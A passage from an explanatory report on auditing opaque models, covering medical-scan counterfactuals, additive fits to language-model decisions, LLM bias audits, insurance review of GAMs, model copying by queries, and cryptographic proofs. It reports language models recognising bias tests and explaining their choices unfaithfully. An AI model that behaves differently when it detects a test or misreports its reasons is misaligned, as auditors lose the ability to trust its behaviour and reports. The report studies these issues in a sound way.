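log-odds ≈ μ + Σ φᵢnᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼnᵢnⱼ

Here nᵢ is 1 if nodule i is present and 0 if it is absent. The number φᵢ is that nodule's contribution, and φᵢⱼ is the interaction of two nodules. The background μ is Sybil's score for the same scan with no nodules. To calculate these numbers, the researchers need scans of the same patient with different nodules missing, which do not exist. They create them as follows:

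1. Mark every nodule in the scan.
2. Erase each nodule and have a generative image model fill the gap with healthy tissue that matches the surroundings.
3. Assemble scans with every possible combination of nodules. Five nodules make 32 scans.
4. Run Sybil on all of them and calculate the contributions from its scores.

Suppose a patient has two nodules, A and B.

| Nodules left in the scan | Sybil's log-odds | Risk |
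|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| A only | −1.8 | 14.2% |
| B only | −2.6 | 6.9% |
| A and B | −1.7 | 15.4% |

Nodule A contributes +1.2 and nodule B +0.4. Together they add 1.3 instead of 1.6, so their interaction is −0.3. The nodules account for (15.4 − 4.7) / 15.4 = 69% of the estimated risk, and the background accounts for the rest.

Sobieski and colleagues found that in most scans the single contributions alone reproduced Sybil's scores almost perfectly, and that adding pairs removed nearly all the exceptions. They conclude that Sybil behaves like a linear model with pairwise interactions over nodules. But part of this result is automatic. A scan with one nodule gives two scores, which a formula with two numbers will always match. A scan with two nodules gives four scores, and the formula that includes their interaction has four numbers, as in the table. Only scans with three or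 more nodules can test whether pairs are enough, so an auditor should check the fit on those scans separately.

The method also depends on realistic edits, since Sybil might otherwise respond to traces of the editing. Two radiologists could not reliably tell real from edited tissue in 40 small blocks of lung, half of them edited. They were right 57% of the time, but the test was so small that the result is also compatible with a true accuracy of 65%. Another check is more convincing because it used Sybil itself. When the researchers replaced random parts of the lung that contained no nodules and were outside the regions Sybil attended to, its score barely changed. The edits worked less well for unusually large nodules.

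### What the audit of Sybil found

Some of Sybil's mistakes were understandable. In one healthy patient, nodules accounted for 60% of a high risk estimate, nearly all of it from a large, dense lump that a radiologist would also have found suspicious. Other results were worrying:

- In many patients with confirmed cancer, the nodules contributed almost nothing, and the estimate came from the background.
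- In one patient with cancer, Sybil gave a correct high estimate even though the malignant nodules on their own lowered the score. Their interaction cancelled this out, so the background produced nearly all of the risk.
- In one patient without cancer, half of the estimated risk came from two electrodes attached to the skin of the chest.

Sobieski and colleagues found the electrodes with a variation of the method in which the features are regions that Sybil's attention mechanism highlights. The list of nodules could not have revealed them, because electrodes are not nodules. The main method needs only Sybil's outputs and could work on a secret commercial model, but this variation needs access to the inside of the network. An auditor without that access would need another way to decide which regions to edit.

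The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, inserting 20 nodules at roughly 900 places in each of 12 scans. Sybil reacted more strongly to nodules in the upper parts of the lungs, in line with medical knowledge. It reacted less near the outer edge of the lung, which is dangerous because the most common type of lung cancer usually starts there. Distance from the edge explained only 7% of the variation in Sybil's reactions. Letting the effect of distance differ between nodules raised this to 46%, and the malignant nodules were the ones whose effect weakened near the edge. The researchers suspect that the way the network pads the borders of images causes this weakening, but they did not test it.

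The nodule formula differs for every scan. It explains one patient's score in terms a doctor can use, but it gives no curve that holds for all patients, so Sybil is still not globally interpretable. The background term is itself a black box. It rose with age in both datasets, although the evidence in one was borderline, and the formula does not show which parts of the image carry that information. The additive part explains little for the many patients whose risk comes mostly from the background.

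### Varying the facts in a case description

Meaningful features are easier to get with text, because an auditor can write the cases. A description of a loan applicant might state her income, age and education. The auditor changes these facts at random, asks a language model for a decision on each version, and fits an additive model to the decisions with the facts as features. *Digital Gatekeepers*, a 2025 study of GPT models, used 10,000 random immigration cases described by nine attributes, including language skill, profession and country of origin.

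*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) explains why it helps to assign the facts at random. In real records, a fact's apparent effect may come from something else that varies with it. When the facts are assigned at random, nothing else varies with the fact being tested, so the average difference in the output is the effect of changing that fact. Random assignment also removes concurvity, which made it impossible to separate the effects of age and credit history in the lending example.

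The result is more precise if the auditor can see the model's internal scores as well as its answer. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a mortgage test that allows the model only two answers, approve or deny, and records the difference between their scores. That difference is the log-odds of approval, so an auditor can fit a GAM to it directly and detect a small disadvantage even if it does not reverse any of the tested decisions.

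Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how well an additive model predicts such choices. They asked language models to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For every attribute they took the difference between the options, from −2 to +2, and fitted this formula:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

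If efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.9, and drug A is one level better on efficacy and one level worse on safety, the log-odds of choosing A are 0.3, a probability of 57%. The formula correctly predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems. When the models answered the same problem again or in a different order, their two answers agreed only 73% of the time, so some of the formula's errors probably reflect inconsistent choices rather than missing interactions.

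Freedman and Toni also asked the language models which attribute had mattered most. The answer matched the largest contribution in the formula only 61% of the time. Many, but not all, of the mismatches were close calls between two attributes. In 314 cases of disagreement, removing the attribute with the largest contribution changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. An auditor would therefore learn more from the additive fit than from the model's own explanation, at least for these simple choices.

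### Two audits of bias with different results

Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, had 18 models rate applications for credit, jobs and rental housing from 0 to 100. The descriptions stated the applicant's gender, race, age, citizenship and education in all 32 combinations, and everything else stayed the same. An additive regression gave these average effects, in points:

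| | Credit | Job | Rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | +0.53 | +0.37 | +0.72 |
| Black instead of white | +0.94 | +1.14 | +1.62 |
| Degree instead of no degree | +1.54 | +2.13 | +1.22 |

Because every combination appears equally often, each number is the correct average effect even if the attributes interact. The regression could still miss an interaction like the one in the fraud check, and comparing the sum of the effects with a group's real average helps to detect this. For white men without degrees, the lowest-rated group, the additive prediction for credit is the overall average of 77.29 minus half of each effect, or 75.79, and their real average was 75.87. For jobs and housing, the prediction is also within 0.2 points. The three separate effects therefore account for almost all of the group's low position. These figures average over 18 models, but a bank would use only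 one, and individual models can differ from the average. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, rated Black applicants for credit lower than white ones.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reached a different conclusion based on 40,726 requests to five models about jobs, loans and emergency patients. They signalled race and gender only through names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests.

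The two studies found effects of similar size, though their results look different. In the main comparison of ratings, Black applicants gained 0.047 points on a scale of 1 to 5, or about 1.2% of the scale. The effects in Chupilkin's study are 0.9% to 1.6% of the scale. One study used uncorrected tests, while the effect in the other fell short of a stricter standard. The studies also used different models and signals, so the result of one doesn't establish what the other would have found.

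Vohra and Ravikiran show that the form of the test also matters. When models ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect in the rankings. The form of the test also affected whether models detected it. Their free-text answers about rankings of identical applications gave the purpose as testing for bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the candidates also differed in quality. A fit to obvious test cases may therefore describe how a model behaves when it detects a test. Chupilkin's descriptions state the applicant's race outright, which makes detection likely there too.

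An additive fit also covers only the facts that the auditor chose to vary. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that the language model Gemma 3 12B was more likely to approve a loan when the application was in flawless English than when the same application contained errors. The difference was small, about 3.5 percentage points, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the quality of the English only 1% of the time. If the auditor writes every case in the same clean style, the fitted model has no term for writing style, and nothing in the fit shows that one is missing.

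### Cases unlike the ones tested

If an auditor copies the fraud check using only cases in which the employer said no, the check's output always equals the applicant's answer, and an additive copy fits perfectly. But that copy is wrong about every case in which the employer says yes. High fidelity on one kind of case therefore does not guarantee high fidelity on another. For example, Chupilkin's credit applicants all earned $50,000 and had a credit score of 680. The effect of education might be larger, smaller or reversed for someone with a score of 580.

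*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found this problem in real networks. It simplified the internal calculations of trained models and compared the simplified versions with the originals. The two behaved alike on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data, such as code in a programming language absent from the training data, where the simplified version often did worse than the original. These copies were not GAMs, so the evidence is indirect. But they were built from the network's own parameters, and a copy that an auditor fits only to outputs has even less to keep it close to the network's behavior on new cases.

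A good fit also does not show how the network computes its answer. A language model that weighs income against debt and one that has memorised similar cases could make the same decisions on every test, and the auditor would fit the same curves to both. Freedman and Toni therefore treat their formula as a reconstruction of behaviour, not as direct access to the causes of a choice.

Copies that imitate a network's internal signals have a similar weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, warns that such a copy may contain mechanisms that the original lacks, and that researchers who find no mechanism for deception in the copy cannot conclude that the original has none. An auditor can reduce the risk by keeping some unusual cases, such as all applicants with very low credit scores, out of the fit and checking the copy's predictions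 for them against the network's decisions.

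## Can a model be inspected without handing over its parameters?

A model's raw parameters are the stored numbers it uses to compute its output, such as the weights of a spline's basis functions. An auditor can inspect a GAM without them, because its graphs contain the same information in a form people can read. Publishing precise graphs therefore reveals the model even if the owner withholds the parameters, so the owner can keep a GAM secret only by limiting what readers learn about it.

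### How insurance regulators read a GAM

In the United States, insurers file the rules behind their car and home insurance prices with state regulators, who check that the prices are not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The regulators cooperate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose *Appendix B-GAM* (2023) lists what a reviewer may need, and how urgently, when the prices come from a GAM. The appendix covers personal car and home insurance, which the EU's AI Act does not list as high-risk.

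A reviewer learns little from the coefficients of a spline. The curve is a weighted sum of overlapping basis functions, so its height at age 40 may depend on four coefficients, and no single one shows whether 40-year-olds pay more than 30-year-olds. Kloese, Yu and Perez (2024) write in *Non-GLM Model Documentation*, a set of training slides by NAIC staff, that using a different type of spline or more basis functions does not necessarily change the curve much. Two insurers could therefore file very different coefficients for almost the same prices.

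NAIC tells reviewers to look at plots instead. The vertical axis can show either the feature's contribution or the prediction for a "base risk", a reference customer for whom every rating factor is 1. Many insurance models add contributions on a logarithmic scale, so a contribution of 0.2 multiplies the predicted cost by e^0.2, or about 1.22. The insurer should draw confidence limits on either kind of plot. Reviewers then judge whether the curve's shape makes sense and whether it continues sensibly where data are sparse.

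They also apply the "horizontal line test". A feature fails if a flat line could run through its whole confidence band, because the data are then compatible with the feature having no effect. Here are invented confidence limits for two features, each with three values.

| | Low value | Medium value | High value | Does a flat line fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | −0.10 to 0.06 | −0.04 to 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.16 | Yes, at 0.04 |
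| Feature B | −0.20 to −0.08 | −0.04 to 0.06 | 0.10 to 0.22 | No |

A flat line fits within the limits if the highest lower limit is no greater than the lowest upper limit. For feature A, these limits are 0.02 and 0.06, so a flat line fits and the feature fails. For feature B, they are 0.10 and −0.08, so no flat line fits and the feature passes.

The test is quick, but it can wrongly pass or fail a feature. The bands are usually pointwise, so a useless feature with enough values on the axis may pass by chance. Two features that share one effect may both have wide bands and fail, even though the model needs at least one of them. With millions of policies, a feature can pass even if it barely changes prices.

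Formal significance tests have a similar weakness. Kloese and colleagues warn that the p-values from the R package mgcv are too low because they don't account for uncertainty about how smooth the curve should be. NAIC suggests that a regulator who normally accepts p-values below 0.05 might require 0.03 for smoothed terms. The number of features the insurer tried also matters. If an insurer tests 1,000 useless features independently, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.001 is 63%.

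### Four levels of request

NAIC ranks each item by when a reviewer needs it.

| Level | When the reviewer needs it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To begin the review | Plots with confidence limits, a list of all features, the link function, the treatment of missing data |
| 2 | To continue, for all but the most basic models | How the terms combine into a prediction, precautions against overfitting, stability over time |
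| 3 | When Levels 1 and 2 leave concerns unresolved | Concurvity, correlations between features, a reason why each feature should affect costs, a price calculator |
| 4 | When serious concerns remain | The smoothing parameter λ, basis functions, features tried and rejected, 5 to 10 sample records with the model's outputs |

Basis functions are normally at Level 4 but move up to Level 2 if they differ greatly from those in mgcv. Even then, a reviewer does not need the exact formula and can ask for an example of how the functions combine into a curve. For EBMs, which have no spline coefficients and may lack the usual p-values, the NAIC advises reviewers to ask for whatever serves the same purpose.

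Reviewers are told to start with the plots and look deeper only if something seems wrong. That works for a strange jump or an implausible slope, but less well for concurvity, because a curve distorted by a correlated feature can look reasonable. A reviewer who saw only one of the three conflicting age graphs in the earlier lending example might never reach Level 3. Concurvity figures are easy to produce, so it would be sensible to ask for them at the start. As a rule of thumb, Kloese and colleagues consider a smoothed term problematic if mgcv's most pessimistic concurvity measure, which runs from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.8.

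Reviewers can obtain the whole model without seeing a coefficient. At Level 2, NAIC wants a description of the terms complete enough to calculate the prediction for "any real or hypothetical set of inputs". At Level 3, a reviewer can request a spreadsheet that calculates the price, though NAIC notes that this may be proprietary. The guidance therefore does little to keep the model secret from regulators.

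### What a review does not cover

Kloese and colleagues list the GAM guidance as adopted in spring 2023. It was still approved NAIC material in 2025, when NAIC (2025) reprinted it in a draft manual for the staff who help states review models. The responsible task force adopted the manual on 4 November 2025, according to NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2026), a collection of meeting papers. The draft required states to collect a checklist of documents before requesting a review, but it included a checklist only for generalized linear models, the simpler relatives of GAMs. Checklists for other models were still to be added.

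Under the manual, NAIC staff who review a model do not recommend accepting or rejecting it or any of its features. They also do not run a separate analysis of whether the features are correlated with characteristics that insurers may not use, or whether prices fall more heavily on a protected group. Each state decides those questions under its own law. To answer them, a state needs data on the groups as well as the model's curves, as Amsterdam's experience showed.

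Outsiders can easily mistake the NAIC team's review of a model for acceptance. At the task force's meeting in December 2025, its chair, Christian Citarella, corrected a consulting firm that had told a webinar audience the team had accepted its model. NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2025) describes the team's reports as working papers that help state regulators with their own reviews, so two states can read the same report and reach opposite decisions.

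NAIC expects many of the listed items to be confidential or trade secrets. State law determines which ones, and NAIC warns insurers that a filing may become public. NAIC keeps its own reports in a database that only regulators can open. If someone demands the confidential material, the standard agreement between NAIC and a state requires NAIC to notify the state and to resist disclosure unless the state consents or a court orders it.

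Neither insurers nor consumer groups were satisfied with these arrangements. NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2025), the minutes of an August meeting, records that an insurers' association wanted more precise confidentiality rules and a list of the participating states. At the same meeting, Michael DeLong of the Consumer Federation of America complained that policyholders cannot see which facts go into their risk scores and so cannot correct mistakes, a problem that a regulator's private inspection does not solve.

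### A full set of graphs is the model

Suppose a bank refuses to publish its curves but lets anyone type in an applicant's details and see the exact score in log-odds. An outsider re-enters the details of the applicant from the first section, who scored −1.4, but gives her 15 years in the same job, and the score falls to −1.6. With her real job history but no debt, it is −2.2. The job change therefore lowers the score by 0.2 and the debt change lowers it by 0.8. If the model has no pairwise terms, the outsider can work out that she would score −1.4 − 0.2 − 0.8 = −2.4 with both advantages, without entering that combination.

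The same method recovers the whole model. Suppose it has 15 features, each with 20 known levels, and no pairwise terms.

1. Enter one applicant with every feature at its first level. This takes one query.
2. Change one feature at a time to each of its other 19 levels, keeping the rest fixed. This takes 15 × 19 = 285 queries.
3. To score anyone else, start from the first result and add the differences for that person's levels.

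After 1 + 15 × 19 = 286 queries, the outsider can reproduce the score of all 20¹⁵ possible applicants, about 33 billion billion. No method can do it with fewer queries, because the model has 286 independent numbers and each exact score gives one equation. The outsider still doesn't know where the zero line belongs on each graph, since that depends on the bank's training data, but copying the scores doesn't require it.

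If the bank publishes the curves at full resolution, a competitor doesn't even need the queries. It can read off the 300 heights and the constant and start scoring applicants the same day. The bank can still keep secret how it arrived at the curves, including its data, its discarded features and its training settings.

Pairwise terms make copying slower. Each one adds 19 × 19 = 361 independent numbers, so a model with ten known pairs takes 3,896 queries instead of 286. Copying also takes more queries when the outsider doesn't know where a curve's steps are. If a curve for income has a single step between 0 and €100,000, an outsider can locate it to the nearest euro in about 17 queries by repeatedly halving the range. With many steps the search takes longer, and the outsider may miss a narrow spike.

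Explanations to customers can leak the model too. If the bank's refusal letters gave the exact contribution of every feature, 20 applicants could in principle reconstruct the entire model by pooling their letters, provided that together they covered every level of every feature. Real applicants would overlap more, so more letters would be needed, but a consumer group could collect thousands.

### What less detail protects, and what it costs

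An owner can round the scores so that copying the model takes more queries, but this does not prevent copying if the owner allows enough of them. Suppose two levels differ by 0.24 and a bank rounds each score to the nearest 0.1. An outsider who compares the levels for one applicant will see a difference of 0.2 or 0.3. Across many applicants whose other features vary, the outsider will see 0.3 about 40% of the time and 0.2 about 60% of the time, and can average these to recover 0.24.

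Rounding the published curves is more effective because there is nothing to average, but it also affects the auditor. If the bank rounds the contributions of 15 features to the nearest 0.1, the error in one person's total is typically about 0.11, enough to move a risk of 20% by about two percentage points. In the worst case, the errors add up to 0.75, and an apparent risk of 20% could be anything from 11% to 35%. An auditor could still see the shape of each curve but could not check decisions close to the bank's limit.

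Using coarser graphs, with five bands per feature instead of 20 levels, reduces what the bank discloses from 286 independent numbers to 61. A competitor would still learn which features matter and roughly how much. But coarser graphs can also hide faults from auditors. Suppose the model adds 0.6 for people aged 23 and 24 and subtracts 0.2 for people aged 25 and 26. If one band covers all four ages and each half has the same number of people, the graph shows only the average, +0.2, and the jump at 25 disappears. Auditors find sudden jumps more easily than most other faults in these models, so coarse graphs remove much of the reason for using a GAM.

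A bank could also return only decisions. An auditor cannot work out the scale of the score from these, because a model that doubled everyone's distance from the cutoff would approve and refuse the same people. The auditor can still find many cases in which changing a postcode reverses the outcome, but will miss a penalty that does not reverse any of the tested decisions.

Restricting access protects the owner without blurring the curves. An auditor can study the exact graphs under a duty of confidentiality, as state insurance regulators do, or write tests for the owner to run and receive only totals, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. The public then has to trust the auditor, and the auditor has to trust that the owner has shown or tested the model it really uses. Cryptographic proofs, the subject of the next section, are meant to remove the need for the second kind of trust.

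### Curves that reveal people in the training data

Published curves can also reveal information about the people whose records trained the model. Suppose a bank publishes the default rate in each income band, and the highest band has four borrowers, one of whom defaulted, for a rate of 25%. Next month a fifth borrower joins the band and the rate rises to 40%. Anyone who can identify the new borrower can tell that he defaulted. A GAM's curve responds in the same direction, although it is not a simple rate, and one person's effect on it is largest where data are sparse.

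Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on such leaks. It requires a training method to include randomness, so that the published model would have been almost as likely without any given person's record. For any set of possible published models:

P(model in the set, with her record) ≤ e^ε × P(model in the set, without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5, her record can multiply the probability of any result by at most 1.65, apart from the tiny allowance δ. At ε = 1 the limit is 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is almost 3,000, which gives very little protection.

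Harsha Nori and colleagues, who released the EBM software, published a differentially private version in a 2021 paper, *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*. This version adds random noise to the number of people in each bin and to the sum of the residuals in each leaf of a tree. The trees split at random points, so choosing the splits reveals nothing about anybody. Developers can edit the finished curves, for instance to smooth out a noisy bump, without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as they do not look at the private data again.

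Nori and colleagues tested the method on several datasets and found that it lost little accuracy, even with strong privacy. But the loss may be uneven. If the noise in a sum of residuals has a standard deviation of 50, it shifts the average residual by about 0.005 in a leaf of 10,000 people, but by about 1 in a leaf of 50, which is as large as a residual can be. The curve is therefore least reliable for small groups, and errors there barely affect overall accuracy. An auditor of a private EBM should ask for ε and for the approximate number of people behind each part of a curve, because an odd jump may be noise that the developer added for privacy.

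Differential privacy protects borrowers, not the bank's trade secrets. A competitor can copy a private EBM with 286 queries as easily as any other.

### What the person is owed in the EU

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as too weak. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, as case C-203/22. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the court, summarizes its judgment of 27 February 2025 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

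The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet this duty, because an algorithm is not concise or intelligible enough. The court suggests it may be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

A GAM makes it easy to calculate which changes to an application would have reversed a decision. A bank could tell a refused applicant that having no debt would have reversed its decision, but that even 15 years in the same job would not. This would give her useful information about her own case while revealing very little about the model to a competitor.

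The administrative court in Vienna that referred the case had considered much fuller disclosure. cdbf.ch's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary on banking law, lists what that court thought the customer should receive:

- the data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the customer received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value
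- the scores that the same rule gave to other people in the six months before and after

For an EBM, the formula is a sum and the intervals are the model's bins, so the customer could recalculate the score. The other people's scores would help check whether the company applied the same rule to everyone. According to cdbf.ch, the judgment does not necessarily entitle a person to the complete algorithm.

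However, a company cannot refuse to explain a decision just by invoking a trade secret. If it believes the explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The person may therefore see less than the authority or court does. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

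In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) reviews earlier cases in which people demanded source code or scoring formulas under the GDPR. Courts generally allowed companies to withhold source code and exact parameters and instead disclose the kinds of data used and the main factors. An appeal court in Amsterdam required disclosure only of the weights that factors carry across all cases. Such averages can mislead an individual, since income might matter most across all customers even when one applicant was refused because of a short credit record.

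Górski argues that even complete formulas and weights would not help most applicants, who need reasons that connect the facts of their case with the relevant rules. This is a fair objection to sending people a page of coefficients, and the test at JPMorgan, in which even professionals struggled with log-odds, supports it. It is a weaker objection to disclosure in general, because an auditor can use a formula that an applicant cannot. Auditors and applicants should therefore receive different information.

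Górski expects the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, rather than Article 86 of the AI Act, to govern the right to an explanation in credit decisions, because the directive has its own rule on automated creditworthiness assessments. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment would still be relevant, since the directive uses much the same language as the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have a narrower duty. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to obtain them. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) summarises the rules as they stood in October 2026. The reasons must relate to factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The official commentary does not require the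 lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender may state only "length of residence".

Such a notice reveals almost nothing about the shape of a curve. An applicant learns that her credit record mattered, but not whether one more year would have been enough. She would learn that from the kind of explanation the EU court suggests.

Even this short list depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with when it says that a factor lowered her chances, and she cannot see that choice. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the accepted methods include comparing her with all applicants and with those at or slightly above the passing score. Suppose that in our bank each feature's contribution averages zero among all applicants, and that people who were only just approved average +0.5 for credit record, −0.2 for debt and −0.1 for time in the job.

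| | Her contribution | Gap to all applicants | Gap to those just approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit record | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Debt relative to income | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Time in the same job | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Total | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.4 |

The applicant's main problem is her short credit record when she is compared with all applicants, but her debt when she is compared with those who were narrowly approved, many of whom also had short records. Both explanations are true, but they would lead to different advice.

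Sudjianto and Burakov found the same reversal in a simulation with boosted trees. One applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit card limits. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the missed payments were the leading reason for the refusal. When the same model and applicant record were used but the comparison was with people who had narrowly passed with more similar payment histories, and who used 27% of their credit on average, the leading reason was credit use.

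A lender using a black-box model also has to choose a method of dividing the gap among the features. In a GAM with no pairwise terms, each feature's share is calculated by subtraction, as in the table. A supervisor who has the curves and the comparison group's average contributions can therefore recalculate the reasons in any refusal letter and check whether the lender uses the same comparison group for everyone.

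## Can cryptography vouch for a model nobody outside may see?

An insurer uses a model to accept or refuse claims and wants to keep it secret from competitors. An auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate, and customers want to know that the insurer still uses the model that passed the audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain how two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, can meet all three wishes. Unlike the journalists in Amsterdam, an auditor with these tools does not have to take the model owner's word for the results.

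### A sealed record and a proof

A commitment is a sealed record that fixes one model. To make a simple one, the insurer puts all the model's numbers into a file, adds a long random number and publishes the file's hash, a short code that anyone with the file can recalculate. The commitment is binding, because the insurer cannot find a different model with the same hash. It is also hiding, because nobody can work back from the hash to the model. The random number stops a competitor from identifying the model by guessing likely ones and comparing their hashes.

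A zero-knowledge proof lets the insurer convince the auditor that a statement about the committed model is true. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lists three requirements: an honest insurer can always prove a true statement, a dishonest one has a negligible chance of proving a false one, and the auditor learns nothing about the model except that the statement is true.

Many cryptographic systems let an auditor check a statement about secret numbers without seeing them. They encode the numbers as polynomials and turn the statement into an equation between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 or less agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the auditor tests the equation at one point chosen at random from 2⁶⁴, a false equation has less than a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of passing. The insurer has to commit to the polynomials before it learns the point, and random numbers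 mixed into them hide the model.

The whole procedure has three steps:

1. The insurer commits to its model and publishes the commitment.
2. It proves to the auditor that the committed model has some property, such as an error rate below 5%.
3. With each later decision, it sends the customer a proof that the committed model produced that decision from the customer's data.

If the insurer switches models after the audit, it can no longer produce the proofs in step 3. This safeguard works only if everyone checks against the same published commitment, and it doesn't stop an employee from overruling the model.

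### Two working systems

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) present a system called ZKAudit in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. The model's owner first commits to the training data and the finished model, and proves that the agreed training procedure produces that model from that data. An outsider can then ask a question about the data or the model, such as whether a recommender system ranks some item suspiciously low, and the owner returns the answer with a proof. The data and the network's weights stay secret, but its architecture (the number, size and type of its layers) becomes public.

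A bank that fears a discrimination claim has a motive to give a refused applicant a harmless-looking explanation, perhaps one calculated from a different model. ExpProof lets the bank prove that it produced the explanation by running LIME correctly on the committed model. In the main tests, LIME generated 300 artificial cases close to the applicant, got the model's prediction for each, fitted a linear rule to the predictions and reported the rule's five largest weights. The bank and the applicant each supply a random number, so neither can choose the artificial cases. The bank then proves that its linear rule is close to the best possible one, which takes less computation than proving every step of the search for it. Here too, the model's architecture is public.

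| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time to produce it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | One training step on one image | 48–328 seconds | 9 KB |
| ZKAudit | Small recommender system | One training step on one example | 3–24 seconds | 4.6 KB |
| ExpProof | Neural network with two layers of 16 units | One explanation | 1.17 minutes | 10.4 KB |
| ExpProof | Random forest of 5 or 6 trees | One explanation | 2.02 minutes | 16.2 KB |

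The ranges for ZKAudit depend on how precisely the proof represents the model's numbers. Checking a proof takes about a hundredth of a second with ZKAudit and just over a tenth with ExpProof, so the owner does nearly all of the computation.

Proving how a model was trained takes a long time. One of the ZKAudit datasets has 1,020 photographs of flowers. At 328 seconds each, the proofs for a single pass through them would take one machine 93 hours to produce in sequence. Answering questions about a finished model is much cheaper. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated where a film stood in a recommender's ranking to within five percentage points for $0.42, and to within one point for $10.59.

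ExpProof's models are tiny, and a large lender would need a minute or two of computing for every explanation. A GAM would avoid most of this computation because its explanation consists of the contributions themselves. The lender would only have to prove that each number it gives the applicant is the right entry in the committed model.

### What an insurer could prove about a GAM

Suppose the insurer also uses a GAM to decide which applicants to insure, and a higher score makes acceptance more likely. Proof systems usually work with whole numbers, so the insurer stores each contribution in hundredths of a point.

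| Feature | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, from lowest to highest | −30 | −5 | +10 | +25 |
| Nationality, in four groups | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoking, from never to heavy | +40 | +10 | −20 | −60 |

The auditor never sees this table, but the insurer can prove statements about it that reduce to simple arithmetic:

- **Nationality contributes nothing.** All four of its values equal zero.
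- **The score never falls as income rises.** Subtracting each income value from the next gives 25, 15 and 15, and none of these is negative.
- **No feature can move the score by more than one point.** The gaps between the highest and lowest values are 55, 0 and 100, and none exceeds 100.

The last statement limits the gap within a curve and not the curve's height, which depends on where the zero line is.

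Proving that a number isn't negative takes some care, because the arithmetic in these systems wraps around at a large prime number, as hours do on a clock. If the prime were 1,009, the system would store a difference of −3 as 1,006. The insurer therefore proves that each difference is on a public list of allowed numbers, such as 0 to 500, which excludes 1,006. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this technique, known as a range proof. For the one-point limit, the insurer commits to two hidden numbers for each feature, then proves that all of the feature's values lie between them and that the two numbers are at most 100 apart.

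Pairwise terms require more checks, but the checks are no harder. Nationality must also have zero effect in every map that includes it. If income shares a map with age and each has 20 bands, the combined effect of income must not decrease as income rises in any age band. Checking this takes 19 × 20 = 380 comparisons. A spline or a small neural network has no table, but the insurer can divide the feature into narrow bands, calculate one value for each, and commit to the resulting table as its model.

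These statements hold for every possible applicant. Proofs about ordinary neural networks usually cover much less. Zhong and colleagues' system, PANDA, proves that small changes to one particular input cannot change the network's decision. For networks with 2.9 million parameters, each proof took about four to six minutes to produce and was 17 to 32 megabytes in size. The version they timed left out the step that keeps the model secret, and they expect that step to increase the time by a small constant factor. Because PANDA relies on approximate limits, it sometimes cannot prove a true statement.

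### Has anyone built this for GAMs?

There seems to be no published proof system designed for GAMs or EBMs, but one for logistic regression would come close. A GAM with bands is a logistic regression in which each band is a separate yes-or-no feature. For example, the feature "income is in band 2" is 1 or 0 and has a weight of −5. Each cell of a pairwise map can also be a yes-or-no feature. A traditional credit scorecard, which awards points for each band, has the same form.

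Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *FairZK*. It proves a fairness score for a secret logistic regression from the model's weights and public statistics about two groups. With 10 to 57 features, a laptop produced each proof in 3 to 6 milliseconds, and each took up 1.5 to 1.6 megabytes. The method relies on range proofs, as the checks on the insurer's table would. A GAM with 15 features, each split into 20 bands, has only 300 values, so its proofs would probably take well under a second, but confirming this would require building the system.

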